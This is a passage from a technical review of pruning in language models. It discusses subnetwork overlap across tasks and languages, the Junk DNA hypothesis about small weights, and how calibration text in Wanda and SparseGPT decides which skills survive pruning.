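A smaller experiment largely avoids this problem. Prasanna and colleagues took the heads and MLPs that survived pruning with all five seeds, which for most tasks held 10% to 26% of the weights. They compared this set with an equally large set of the parts least likely to survive, and with a random set drawn from the remaining parts. After retraining on MNLI, the three sets scored 0.76, 0.77 and 0.75, in that order. On CoLA, which is scored by a correlation, they scored 0.49, 0.13 and 0.15.

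The researchers report that the other two sets did nearly as well as the survivors on six of the nine tasks. Three of those six (MRPC, RTE and WNLI) aren't useful for comparing the sets, because all three sets scored close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. On the other three (MNLI, QQP and SST-2), the different sets worked about equally well. The survivors were clearly better on CoLA, STS-B and QNLI.

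A bad subnetwork that learns MNLI after being reset and retrained has weights that could serve the task, but the original fine-tuned model may not have been using them for it. Before retraining, the bad heads and MLPs from the main experiment scored 0.60 on MNLI, and the good ones scored 0.76. The pretrained weights clearly helped, though. After retraining, the bad heads and MLPs averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks, while a subnetwork of the same size with random starting weights averaged 0.52.

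### The same task with another seed

The choice of heads also varied between seeds on the same task. Agreement among the five runs ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. At any pruning step, most heads had similarly low importance scores. Many of them could have been pruned next with about equal success, so small differences between runs determined which ones were removed.

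This makes the overlap between tasks hard to interpret. Prasanna and colleagues found somewhat more overlap than they would expect if heads survived independently. MRPC and QNLI, for example, share over half of their good subnetworks. But about half of all heads survived when the researchers pruned heads and MLPs together, and two random halves would share half of their heads on average. With half the heads kept, a kappa of 0.15 to 0.32 means that two runs on the same task share about 58% to 66% of their surviving heads. Two tasks may therefore differ only slightly more than two runs on the same task do.

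The overlaps also did not follow the type of task. The subnetworks for the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, overlapped less than those for MRPC and MNLI. This is weak evidence about what the tasks share, because there was so much variation between seeds.

### A mask from the pretraining task

If many subnetworks can learn a task, one subnetwork might be able to learn every task. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, tested this by finding a subnetwork on one task and then training it on another. They pruned individual weights by magnitude and reset the surviving weights to their pretrained values after each round.

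For each task, they first looked for the sparsest subnetwork that scored within one standard deviation of the full model, which is a stricter test than keeping 90% of the score. The sparsity ranged from 40% on SQuAD, a question-answering task, to 90% on QQP and WNLI. The WNLI figure means little, because the full model scored only 54.9% there and always giving the most common answer scores about 56%. At 70% sparsity on MNLI, the subnetwork scored 82.6%, compared with 67.5% for a random mask on the same pretrained weights.

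For the transfer tests, they pruned every mask to 70% sparsity. Only three of the eleven tasks produced masks that performed as well as the target task's own mask on more than two other tasks. The mask from the pretraining task, filling in hidden words, transferred best. It did at least as well as the target task's own mask on every task, and they call it universal.

The word needs some care, because many of the tasks' own masks no longer matched the full model at 70% sparsity. On CoLA at that sparsity, the pretraining mask scored 46.7, which was better than the 39.4 from CoLA's own mask but well below the full model's 54.5. At 50% sparsity, CoLA's own mask did better, scoring 53.8 against 51.6 for the pretraining mask. The losses were much smaller on many other tasks. On SST-2 at 70% sparsity, for example, the pretraining mask scored 91.9% and the full model 92.1%.

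The CoLA result also shows that the mask found on a task may not contain the best weights for that task. CoLA has fewer than 9,000 training examples, and masks from tasks with more data tended to transfer better. But the amount of data is only part of the explanation, because the pretraining mask still scored 44.2 on CoLA when the researchers restricted the pretraining task to as many examples as CoLA has. The pretraining mask may keep weights that are useful for language in general and that CoLA's own mask discards when it can keep only 30% of the weights.

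The overlap between masks was a poor guide to how well they transferred. Chen and colleagues report that the masks from the fine-tuning tasks had more than 90% of their pruned weights in common, yet they transferred poorly. The pretraining mask differed more from the others and transferred best. A likely reason for the high overlap is that fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights only slightly, so the same weights tend to be smallest whatever the task. The few differences between the masks can still matter, but they barely affect an overlap averaged over millions of weights.

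### Overlap between languages, with a same-language baseline

Multilingual BERT is a version of BERT pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. In *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models*, Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2022) used it to ask whether different languages need different weights. They found masks for up to eleven languages on each of three tasks: filling in hidden words, finding names in a text, and XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI.

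They compared masks at 50% sparsity, where two random masks have an IoU of 0.33. When they pruned for the same language with different seeds, the masks had an average IoU of 0.99 for finding names and 0.92 for each of the other two tasks. Masks for different languages overlapped much less on all three tasks, so variation between seeds can't explain the difference between languages. It might explain much of the difference between tasks in the study by Prasanna and colleagues.

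As with the image classifiers of Csordás and colleagues, the high agreement doesn't rule out spare weights, because every search started from the same weights. The baseline varied only the seed. A stricter baseline would use two different samples of text in the same language, because Wikipedia articles in Chinese and English differ in subject as well as language.

Transfer tests suggest that a mask found for one language keeps most of what is needed for another. For filling in hidden words in English, the English mask gave the best perplexity, 4.63 (lower is better). Masks from other languages gave 4.74 to 5.00, far better than the 10.92 from a random mask.

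Again, the highest overlap did not produce the best transfer. Masks for finding names overlapped most between languages, but a mask from another language never matched the target language's own mask. On German, the German mask scored 88.8, and masks from other languages scored about 87.4 to 87.8. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that this task depends on knowing which people and places a language's texts mention. On XNLI, by contrast, the English and French masks worked for every other language tested. This difference may be partly because the XNLI examples are translations of the same sentences, so their subject matter is the same in every language.

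As with CoLA, every other language's mask scored higher on Urdu in XNLI than Urdu's own. A language with little pretraining data may give a poor signal about which weights to keep, even for that language.

Transfer became considerably worse at 80% sparsity. The researchers infer that heavier pruning removes weights that several languages can use and keeps those specific to the language and task. They also tested transfer between tasks in English, French and Chinese. Contrary to the result for the original BERT, the pretraining mask did not reliably perform as well as the target task's own mask, though the average loss was under two points. They ran this test at 50% sparsity, where a task's own mask still performs well and is therefore harder to match.

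### Language-specific neurons in Llama

More recently, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, looked for neurons that respond to particular languages in larger models. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights, and three other models in 21 languages. For each neuron in the feedforward layers, they measured how often it was active on text in each language, scaled these frequencies to add up to 1, and computed their entropy, which is low when a few languages account for most of the activity. A neuron active equally often in all 21 languages has an entropy of ln 21 (about 3.04), while one active equally often in just two has an entropy of ln 2 (about 0.69). They discarded neurons that were rarely active in any language, then kept those with the lowest entropy.

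Related languages shared many of these neurons. Swedish and Danish shared 290, about three quarters of each language's set (IoU about 0.61). Dutch and Afrikaans shared 250 (IoU about 0.50). Chinese, Hindi and Tibetan shared very few with languages written in the Latin alphabet. The small overlap may reflect the script as much as the language, and similar spelling may contribute to the overlap between Swedish and Danish.

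These sets are not subnetworks that can process a language alone. The method excludes neurons that are active in every language, even if they are necessary, so it exaggerates how separate the languages are. It can show which languages share distinctive neurons, but not how much of the model they share.

The researchers asked Llama short questions in one language and tried to make it answer in another. Adding the target language's typical activity to that language's neurons worked in 43% of cases, and also switching off the neurons for the question's language raised this to 55%. This is evidence that the neurons help choose the output language, which is a narrower function than knowing its grammar and vocabulary.

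Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* by testing whether such neurons are the best ones to fine-tune when teaching a model more of a language. They fine-tuned only the weights attached to these neurons, 0.2% to 1% of the model, in 12 languages with relatively little training data. As a control, they fine-tuned the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives Llama's average scores.

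| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Random neurons | Language neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English (FLORES) | 28.8 | 31.0 | 31.4 |
| Translation from English (FLORES) | 11.6 | 15.8 | 16.6 |
| Reading comprehension in the language | 66.5 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| General tests in English | 63.1 | 58.8 | 63.0 |

Training random neurons produced translation almost as good as training the language neurons did. But it damaged reading comprehension and general ability, while training the language neurons did not. Depth may explain part of this difference, because the language neurons were concentrated in the later layers and the random ones were spread evenly. Training a random set with as many neurons in each layer as the language set would separate the effect of depth from the effect of which neurons were chosen.

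## Small weights and hard tasks: the Junk DNA hypothesis

Magnitude pruning is based on the assumption that small weights matter least. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that small weights can be removed safely only for easy tasks. In their view, a pretrained language model's small weights hold knowledge needed for hard tasks, and further training can't repair the damage from removing them. The name refers to DNA that doesn't code for protein, which biologists once dismissed as junk but later found to include sequences that regulate genes.

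Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) published a revised version with different experiments and a broader claim. They suggest that, across tasks of all difficulties, there may be no set of weights that a language model can lose without lasting damage to some task, which would mean that it has no dead weight.

### Six ways to vary difficulty

Two tasks usually differ in many ways besides difficulty, so most of the experiments vary the difficulty of one kind of task. The first setting in the table used RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved pretraining. The others used the 7 or 13 billion weight version of Vicuna, a chatbot made by fine-tuning LLaMA.

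| What varies | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Data for fine-tuning | all the training examples | a small share of them |
| Options in a multiple-choice question | two | four |
| Text supplied with a question | a short passage containing the answer | a longer passage, or none |
| Worked examples in the prompt | five | none |
| Gap between human and model scores | small | large |
| Form of the answer | choosing an option | writing out a fact |

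Yin and colleagues measure a task's difficulty as the gap between the human score and the model's score, divided by the human score. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, people score 95% and Vicuna-13B scores 78%, so the difficulty is about 18%. It is 38% for HellaSwag, which asks what happens next in a scene, and 60% for OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They acknowledge that this measure misses tasks that both people and models find hard.

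They removed the smallest weights in one step and compared the pruned model with the dense one. In the easy settings, the models could lose 10% to 15% of their weights without a drop in performance. The 2023 version, which used a partly different set of tests, put this figure at 30% to 50% and reported much lower limits on hard tasks. When RoBERTa had only 10% or 25% of the fine-tuning data, it could lose at most 20% of its weights. Vicuna-7B became worse at answering questions without a supporting text after losing only 5% to 10%.

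### What a steeper decline can show

These results are good evidence that small weights matter, and that an easy test can miss the damage from removing them. They are much weaker evidence that hard and easy tasks use different weights.

The weights an easy task needs could all be among those a hard task needs. If the easy task needs the largest 60% of the weights and the hard one needs the largest 90%, removing the smallest 20% damages only the hard task. The results would look the same if the hard task relied on a separate group of small weights. The researchers always removed the smallest weights first, so they could not have found any larger weights that only the easy task needs.

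Removing small weights might harm a hard task more than an easy one even if both depend equally on every weight. The removal slightly disturbs the signals throughout the model. If the right answer scores well above the alternatives on easy questions but only slightly above them on hard ones, the same disturbance will change more of the hard answers.

The experiments also lack a comparison with removing the same number of larger weights. The closest substitute is a test in the 2023 version, where Yin and colleagues pruned Vicuna-7B with Wanda and SparseGPT as well as by magnitude. With all three methods, performance fell more on questions without a supporting text than on questions with one. They interpret this as extending their hypothesis to other measures of importance. But recalling facts may just be sensitive to losing weights of any size, and the test can't settle this because Wanda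 also tends to remove small weights.

### Guessing, prompt length and other confounds

Some of the extra damage on harder tasks could come from how the researchers measure it. They usually divide the pruned model's score by the dense model's, without first subtracting the score a model would get by guessing.

Suppose the dense model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest, and pruning reduces what it knows to 20%. With two options per question, its accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, which is 86% of the dense score. With four options, it falls from 55% to 40%, which is 73% of the dense score. The model loses the same knowledge in both cases, but the loss looks larger with four options. The comparison between choosing an option and writing out a fact has the same problem, because guessing almost never produces the right fact.

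Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) show the size of this effect in *The Unseen Frontier*, where they pruned Llama-2-7B with eight methods. At 80% sparsity, seven of the eight pruned models scored about 53% on RTE, roughly what a model gets by always giving the same answer. The dense model scored only 63%, so even a model that always gives the same answer would keep about 84% of its score. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the dense model scored 76% and the version pruned with Wanda scored 27%. RTE would look far more robust than ARC-Easy by Yin and colleagues' measure, although pruning had destroyed both skills.

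Prompt length can't explain the whole pattern, because longer prompts don't always go with harder tasks. Five worked examples lengthen the prompt but make the task easier, and questions with no passage have the shortest prompts but are the hardest. Among questions with a passage, however, difficulty increases with length, so a pruned model that had only become worse at reading long texts would produce the same result there.

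The experiment that varied the amount of fine-tuning data has a different confound. RoBERTa was fine-tuned after pruning, so having fewer examples made the task harder to learn and also gave the model less opportunity to recover. It may therefore have tolerated less pruning because it recovered poorly rather than because it needed the small weights more.

### Pruning against quantization

Quantization also compresses a model, but it stores every weight with fewer digits instead of removing some of them. Yin and colleagues compared quantization with pruning by measuring how consistently performance fell as they compressed the model more. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if performance drops further with every increase in compression, whatever the size of the drops.

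In the experiments on passages and answer options, they calculated the correlation separately at each level of difficulty. It ranged from 0.975 to 1.0 for pruning and from 0.316 to 0.872 for quantization. They conclude that pruning separates tasks by difficulty in a way that quantization doesn't.

The correlations alone don't support that conclusion. Each one covers a single level of difficulty, so it doesn't measure whether performance drops more on hard tasks than on easy ones. A value near 1 means only that removing more weights does more damage at that level, as expected. A low correlation can also mean there was little damage. If mild quantization barely changes performance, small random differences determine the order of the scores. The researchers found that some quantization tended to improve performance.

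They also tried low-rank compression, which approximates each weight matrix with one built from fewer independent patterns. The correlations were 0.899 to 0.956, much closer to those for pruning. Low-rank compression doesn't select small weights for removal, so removing small weights isn't the only way to cause a steady decline in performance.

### Results with better pruning methods

Yin and colleagues chose magnitude pruning in a single step so that the missing small weights would be the only initial difference between the two models. They acknowledge that the pruned model would keep more of its performance under other methods, such as pruning repeatedly with retraining in between, or training it to imitate the dense model (distillation).

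Magnitude pruning can also do damage that is largely unrelated to the knowledge in small weights. If it ranks all of a model's weights together, it may remove nearly all of a layer whose weights happen to be small. Yin and colleagues suspect this happened at very high sparsity, where a method that had to keep a fixed number of every eight neighbouring weights did better than one that could remove any weight.

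Lee and colleagues' results show how much the choice of method matters. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B at 50% sparsity. L-ADMM, like SparseGPT, adjusts the remaining weights in each layer.

| Task | Dense | Magnitude | Wanda | L-ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 76.3 | 64.0 | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.4 | 34.9 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 57.1 | 49.1 | 52.6 | 53.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 31.4 | 26.8 | 30.6 | 31.4 |

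OpenBookQA was the hardest of the three tasks that Yin and colleagues ranked by the human–model gap. It lost 15% of its score under magnitude pruning, about the same as HellaSwag. Under L-ADMM it lost nothing, while HellaSwag lost 7%. This is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is weak because OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, which gives its score a standard error of about two percentage points. In the 13-billion-weight model, OpenBookQA did lose more than HellaSwag under L-ADMM, 9% against 6%.

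The two ARC sets are a better comparison, because both contain multiple-choice science questions and almost all have four options. Pruning with Wanda lowered accuracy by about four percentage points on each set. That is 5% of the dense model's score on ARC-Easy and 9% on the harder ARC-Challenge. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from the dense scores first raises these losses to 8% and 22%. So pruning can remove a larger share of the score on harder questions for reasons other than guessing, although the drop in percentage points was about the same on both sets.

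Other recent tests suggest that the type of task matters as well as its difficulty. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) compares ten models and finds that performance declined most gradually on reasoning tasks, while question answering collapsed in almost every model once pruning exceeded 40% to 50%. Yet most people would probably consider reasoning harder. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025), performance fell sharply with sparsity on SciQ, another set of science questions, but was more stable on IMDB, which tests sentiment in film reviews, and PAWS, which tests whether sentences are paraphrases. PAWS was designed to be difficult, so the hypothesis would lead us to expect less stability there, unless the dense model was already close to guessing.

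Better pruning methods still reduce accuracy when they remove half the weights. Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama-2-7B, and the best lowered its average accuracy from 59.7% to 57.7%. Their own method, ELSA, trains the whole model while gradually forcing it towards the required sparsity. At 90% sparsity, the ELSA model had a perplexity of 23 on web text, compared with 181 for the next best method and 7 for the dense model. But its average accuracy was only 38.5%, so text prediction recovered much more than the other skills did.

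### Whether training can repair the loss

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa in four ways to test whether the damage was permanent. The comparison separates the effect of the small weights' original values from the effect of allowing those weights to change during fine-tuning.

| Version | Small weights at the start | Small weights during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | original values | free to change |
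| Frozen | original values | fixed |
| Pruned | zero | fixed at zero |
| Regrown | zero | gradually allowed to change |

The dense and frozen versions did better than the pruned and regrown ones. If the pruned model had only lacked enough adjustable weights, regrowing them should have solved the problem. The researchers conclude that the original values hold knowledge that fine-tuning can't easily restore.

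Fine-tuning with the smallest 90% of the weights frozen matched ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI. On the harder CoLA, CSQA (commonsense questions) and WinoGrande (working out whom or what a pronoun refers to), it did so with up to 70% frozen. A model can therefore depend on a weight's original value without needing to change it for a new task.

But Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, fine-tuning only the small weights and leaving most of the large ones alone. This gave better results than several other memory-saving methods and caused less forgetting of earlier tasks. They suggest that large weights hold the main features learned in pretraining, so changing small ones does less damage. If small weights held most of the knowledge for hard tasks, changing them should have been risky. The two studies don't directly contradict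 each other, because adjusting a weight slightly is different from setting it to zero. Together they suggest that a model can learn a new task by changing different sets of weights, but this is little evidence of where it stores what it already knows.

In the regrowth experiment, fine-tuning on one task did not repair the damage, but this does not show that the damage is irreparable. Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, and a few thousand labelled sentences may not contain the lost information.

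Agarwalla, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained for much longer in *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment*. They pruned Llama-2-7B with SparseGPT, then continued pretraining it while keeping the removed weights at zero. They measured the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Llama-2-7B | Code | Commonsense reasoning | World knowledge |
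|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 16.4 | 63.5 | 46.5 |
| 50% sparsity, before retraining | 3.3 | 60.1 | 29.7 |
| 50% sparsity, after 45 billion tokens | 17.5 | 61.6 | 42.5 |
| 70% sparsity, before retraining | 0.0 | 41.5 | 1.6 |
| 70% sparsity, after 145 billion tokens | 17.5 | 60.1 | 38.4 |

Pruning half the weights barely affected commonsense reasoning but removed most of the model's ability to write code, the kind of uneven damage that Yin and colleagues describe. With the same weights still missing, training on about 2% as much text as the original model had seen restored most of what was lost, so the skills don't require those particular weights.

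The recovery in code is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers added Python programs to the training text. Scores on world knowledge remained about four points below the dense model's at 50% sparsity and eight points below at 70%. Several of the researchers worked for Neural Magic and Cerebras, companies that sold software or chips for running sparse models. SparseGPT doesn't remove exactly the smallest weights, so this study doesn't directly replicate the regrowth experiment.

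Sometimes fine-tuning was enough without the long retraining. When Agarwalla and colleagues pruned half the weights and fine-tuned the model on code, it solved 34.1% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 32.0% for the fine-tuned dense model. They used distillation, so the dense model could supply information missing from the training examples.

Retraining a pruned model may rebuild a skill from new text or build on knowledge that survived in the remaining weights. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested this using the Llama-3.1-8B architecture. They trained a model on 200 billion tokens, removed half its weights with Wanda and retrained it on another 50 billion. It averaged 68.1% over eight tests. An equally sparse model trained from scratch on all 250 billion tokens averaged 67.2%, and one trained only on the last 50 billion averaged 61.6%. The surviving weights therefore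 saved a great deal of training, but a model that never had the removed weights did almost as well when trained on the same total amount of text.

A sparse network can also learn from hard examples if it trains on them while sparse. In *Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024), including Yin, trained image classifiers on the half of the examples that were hardest for a previous model. Most of the sparse networks matched or exceeded the dense one at some level of sparsity. The experiment used images rather than language tasks, but the result fits Yin and colleagues' view that pruned models fail mainly because they lose weights the trained model was already using, not because they have too few weights.

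### Whether any set of weights can go

Yin and colleagues mainly tested removing the smallest weights, a natural candidate for dead weight, and found no set they could remove without harming performance on hard tasks. This is evidence that the smallest weights are not dead weight, but it doesn't establish the broader claim that removing any set of weights would do lasting harm to some task, because removing a different set of the same size might do less damage.

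Removing some very small sets of weights does appear harmless. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) studies individual weights that some models cannot work without. Removing such weights from OLMo-7B multiplied its perplexity by about 4,400. But removing the largest weights, chosen by size alone, from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it changed perplexity by less than 0.1% and had no measurable effect on ARC-Easy or WinoGrande. Size is therefore an unreliable guide to importance among the largest weights too. This is only weak evidence of dead weight, since a harder test might reveal some damage.

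A more direct test of the broader claim would choose which weights to remove by their effect on many tasks, including hard ones, and then measure the damage on tasks not used in that choice. If a thorough search found no sizeable set of weights that could be removed without lasting harm to performance, even with long retraining, that would support the claim much more strongly than removing the smallest weights does.

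## Pruning Llama and Qwen: how the sample text decides which skill survives

Magnitude pruning removes the same weights regardless of what the model will be used for. Wanda and SparseGPT use calibration text to choose which weights to remove, so a researcher can prune a model using code as the calibration text and then test its mathematics, or do the reverse. In *Rethinking Calibration*, Xu and colleagues did this with two language models, Llama-3.1-8B (eight billion weights) and Qwen2.5-7B (seven billion).

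The sample text can change which weights Wanda removes. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose it must remove one of a unit's two weights, 0.5 and 1. If their inputs have sizes of 3 and 1 on code, the scores are 1.5 and 1, so Wanda removes the second weight. If both inputs have a size of 1 on mathematics, the scores are 0.5 and 1, so it removes the first.

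### Two skills that trade places

Xu and colleagues removed 30% to 60% of the weights and did not retrain the models afterwards. Every calibration set had 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in all. They took the text from 15 public collections and from mixtures of them, and averaged each result over eight random seeds.

The tests cover four skills. For general ability, the model answers trivia questions and predicts the last word of a passage. For commonsense, it answers questions from PIQA and ARC-Easy. For code, it writes short programs, and for math, it solves problems ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to harder ones. Retention is the pruned model's score divided by the dense model's.

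The table gives retention for Llama after SparseGPT removed 60% of its weights. C4, a collection of web pages, is the usual choice for calibration, and MetaMath is a set of worked math problems.

| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| MetaMath | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Code-heavy mix | 58.1% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 21.8% |
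| Math-heavy mix | 59.6% | 85.7% | 23.5% | 45.1% |
| Balanced mix | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

With C4 as the sample text, the model lost practically all its ability to write programs. The code-heavy mix preserved well over half of that ability but little of the math, and the math-heavy mix did the opposite. The two mixes differed by 36 points in code and 23 in math. Chance differences between samples don't explain these gaps, because the standard deviation across seeds was at most 1.4 points for each of the four scores.

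The math-heavy and code-heavy mixes may each contain no text for the other skill. Xu and colleagues describe them as reweighted versions of the four-part balanced mix, but label them 4:3:3, a ratio with only three parts. Models pruned with either mix also score about as badly on the other skill as models pruned with the balanced mix when it has no text for that skill (19.9% of code without code text, 18.6% of math without math text).

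They avoid this doubt in another experiment by reporting all four proportions. When half the sequences were code and a sixth were math, the model kept 58.5% of its code ability and 28.1% of its math ability. When those two proportions were swapped, it kept 42.2% of its code ability and 42.5% of its math ability. The trade-off is smaller here, but increasing either skill's share of the sequences at the other's expense still preserved more of that skill and less of the other.

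### Why nested sets are not enough

In the experiment, math and code each did better in the subnetwork where the other did worse. This would be unexpected if all the weights one skill needs were also needed by the other. If code needed every weight that math needs, a subnetwork that kept everything for code would also keep everything for math. If math needed every weight that code needs, a subnetwork good at math would also be good at code.

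This argument holds strictly only if a skill either works or fails completely, and here both skills are partly damaged. Even if one skill's weights were nested inside the other's, a code-heavy mask could drop some shared weights that math needs badly and code needs only a little. But the two skills would then rank the same weights differently, a difference that nesting alone does not explain. Yin and colleagues always removed the smallest weights first, so their decline curves could not rule out nesting in this way.

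Math and code probably share many weights as well. MetaMath contains no programs, yet pruning with it preserved far more code ability than pruning with C4 did (19.9% against 0.4% on Llama, and 39.2% against 6.3% on Qwen). Removing the math text from the balanced mix also lowered code retention from 52.3% to 49.0%, even though code's share of the sequences rose from a quarter to a third. If the two skills only competed for the weights that pruning keeps, code retention should have risen.

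The trade-off appears in a model pruned to 40% of its weights. It doesn't show that the dense model would lose code and keep math after removing only the weights that the code mask keeps. At 30% sparsity there was little to trade off, since average retention over the four skills was 93.3% with C4 and 97.9% with the balanced mix. The conflict was already visible at 40% sparsity, where pruning with MBPP, a set of short Python problems, preserved 91.4% of code performance and 67.4% of math performance, while pruning with GSM8K preserved 76.3% and 87.5%, respectively.

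The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern at 60% sparsity, with smaller losses. Its code-heavy version kept 72.3% of code and 50.8% of math, and its math-heavy version kept 48.5% of code and 63.2% of math.

### What the average concealed

Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Williams and Aletras, which found that the choice of calibration text made only a modest difference to average accuracy on commonsense tests. Xu and colleagues got a similar result on their own two commonsense tests, where average accuracy varied by only 2.85 points across C4, GSM8K, MetaMath and the balanced mix. Code retention varied by 51.9 points across the same four.

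Those two numbers aren't in the same units, since the first is in accuracy and the second in retention. Commonsense retention differed by 3.5 points, so the contrast survives. Guessing explains some of it, though, because it earns about 50% on PIQA and 25% on ARC-Easy but almost nothing on code. (The reported figures contain at least one oddity here. Llama's commonsense retention under magnitude pruning is 20.4%, but guessing should have given at least 37.5% even if the dense model had been perfect.)

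Averaging over all four skills can also hide the differences if gains and losses cancel. When Wanda removed 60% of Llama's weights, average retention was between 34.0% and 34.9% across four single-source calibration sets, but general, code and math retention each varied by 6 to 7 points.

### What a balanced mix recovers

The balanced mix takes 32 sequences for each skill. On Llama, it raised code retention to 52.3%, from 0.4% with C4, while general ability fell by one point. Its average of 58.8% was higher than that of any of the 15 single sources, though it preserved less code than the code-heavy mix and less math than MetaMath. Better sample text changes how the damage is spread and reduces the total, but 60% sparsity is still very damaging to this model, which lost nearly half of its code ability and over 60% of its math ability even with the balanced mix.

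The advantage held on a second set of tests, where GSM8K text preserved 84.5% of math and 7.0% of code, while the balanced mix preserved 74.2% of math and 56.8% of code. The code results are weaker confirmation than they appear, because HumanEval+ and MBPP+ reuse problems from the original code tests and add stricter checks.

Subject matter may not be the only property of the sample text that affects which skill survives. Across the 15 sources, text that the dense model predicted poorly tended to preserve general ability, and text it predicted well tended to preserve code and math. These correlations did not remain significant after correction for the 48 that the researchers tested. One that did was under Wanda, where sources that repeat the same four-word sequences preserved general ability worse, with a rank correlation of −0.79. MBPP is extremely repetitive, so it may harm general ability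 more because it is repetitive than because it is code.

Llama can also write suitable sample text itself. Xu and colleagues asked it for encyclopedia-style articles, everyday scenarios, Python functions and word problems, then selected varied samples within a set range of perplexity for each skill. Llama's average retention was 57.1%, close to its result with the balanced mix, and Qwen did slightly better with this method than with the balanced mix. Covering the four skills was only part of the reason, since Llama's average was 49.2% when they chose the model's samples at random within each skill.

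### Choosing weights and rewriting them

SparseGPT uses the calibration text twice, first to choose which weights to remove and then to adjust the ones that stay. This adjustment can harm a skill even if SparseGPT keeps a weight that the skill needs.

Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each with a weight of 1. On code both inputs equal x, and on math the first is x and the second is 0. If SparseGPT calibrates on code and removes the second weight, it raises the first to 2, as in the earlier example. This keeps the sum on code at 2x but doubles the sum on math from x to 2x. Removing the second weight without adjusting the first would have left math unchanged and halved the sum on code.

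Wanda removes weights without changing the ones it keeps, so its results show the effect of the choice of weights alone. The table compares the heavy mixes under both methods at 60% sparsity.

| Model and method | Code, code-heavy mix | Code, math-heavy mix | Math, code-heavy mix | Math, math-heavy mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SparseGPT | 59.8% | 23.5% | 21.8% | 45.1% |
| Llama, Wanda | 14.7% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
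| Qwen, SparseGPT | 66.8% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen, Wanda | 47.4% | 27.6% | 37.9% | 50.6% |

On Qwen, the trade-off persists under Wanda, so choosing which weights to remove is enough to produce it. The gap between the two mixes is about two thirds of its size under SparseGPT for code and about two fifths for math. On Llama, the math gap disappears, but Wanda destroyed most of both skills there, so the sample text had little left to affect.

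The overall averages suggest the same pattern. On Llama, the balanced mix beat C4 by 18.8 points with SparseGPT but by only 3.8 with Wanda. On Qwen, it beat C4 by 23.9 points with SparseGPT and 13.9 with Wanda.

At 40% sparsity, Llama keeps most of its skills under both methods. Across seven sources of sample text, each used alone, code retention varied by 7.4 points under Wanda and 19.4 under SparseGPT, and math retention varied by 9.1 and 21.2. Wanda's variation is poor evidence that each skill has its own mask, because Wikipedia preserved code best under Wanda, slightly ahead of the Python problems in MBPP.

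These fractions don't separate the effect of choosing which weights to remove from the effect of adjusting the rest, because the two methods also score weights differently and their masks would differ even without the adjustment. Xu and colleagues say that the wider variation under SparseGPT is consistent with an effect of the adjustment but doesn't establish one. A direct test would fix one mask and adjust the remaining weights with different texts, then fix the adjustment text and vary the mask.

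### Pruned reasoning models

Some newer language models, called reasoning models, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Pruning tends to damage them more than ordinary models. Several groups have suspected that the calibration text is the cause, because web pages are very different from the thousands of tokens of reasoning that these models write.

In *OBC-Prune*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) pruned versions of Qwen that had been trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They compared calibration on C4 with calibration on the model's own reasoning, calibration on a filtered selection of that reasoning, and their own method. For their method, they collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 128 math problems. They estimated each sentence's influence by preventing later text from attending to it and measuring how much the model's predictions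 changed. They then gave more weight in calibration to influential sentences in correct solutions and less to those in incorrect ones.

At 50% sparsity under Wanda, the seven-billion-weight model solved 30.0% of a set of competition problems when calibrated on C4, 43.0% when calibrated on its own reasoning and 71.6% with the new method. The dense model solved 88.6%. Wanda doesn't change the weights it keeps, so the differences between the pruned versions come entirely from which weights it kept. ALPS does adjust the remaining weights, and under it the same model scored 76.0% with C4 and 85.8% with the new method. The gap between C4 and the new method was about 10 points under ALPS and 42 under Wanda. This weakens the idea that methods which adjust weights always depend more on the calibration text. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, however, the gap was larger under ALPS, at about 36 points,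 than under Wanda, at about 15.

Pruned models lose some of their accuracy because they fail to stop generating text. Before pruning, 0.8% of the smallest model's answers to the same problems ran to roughly the maximum length. After SparseGPT removed half the model's weights, 52.2% did with C4 and 16.2% with the new method. A low score may therefore mean that the model never reached an answer, rather than that it lost the weights for arithmetic.

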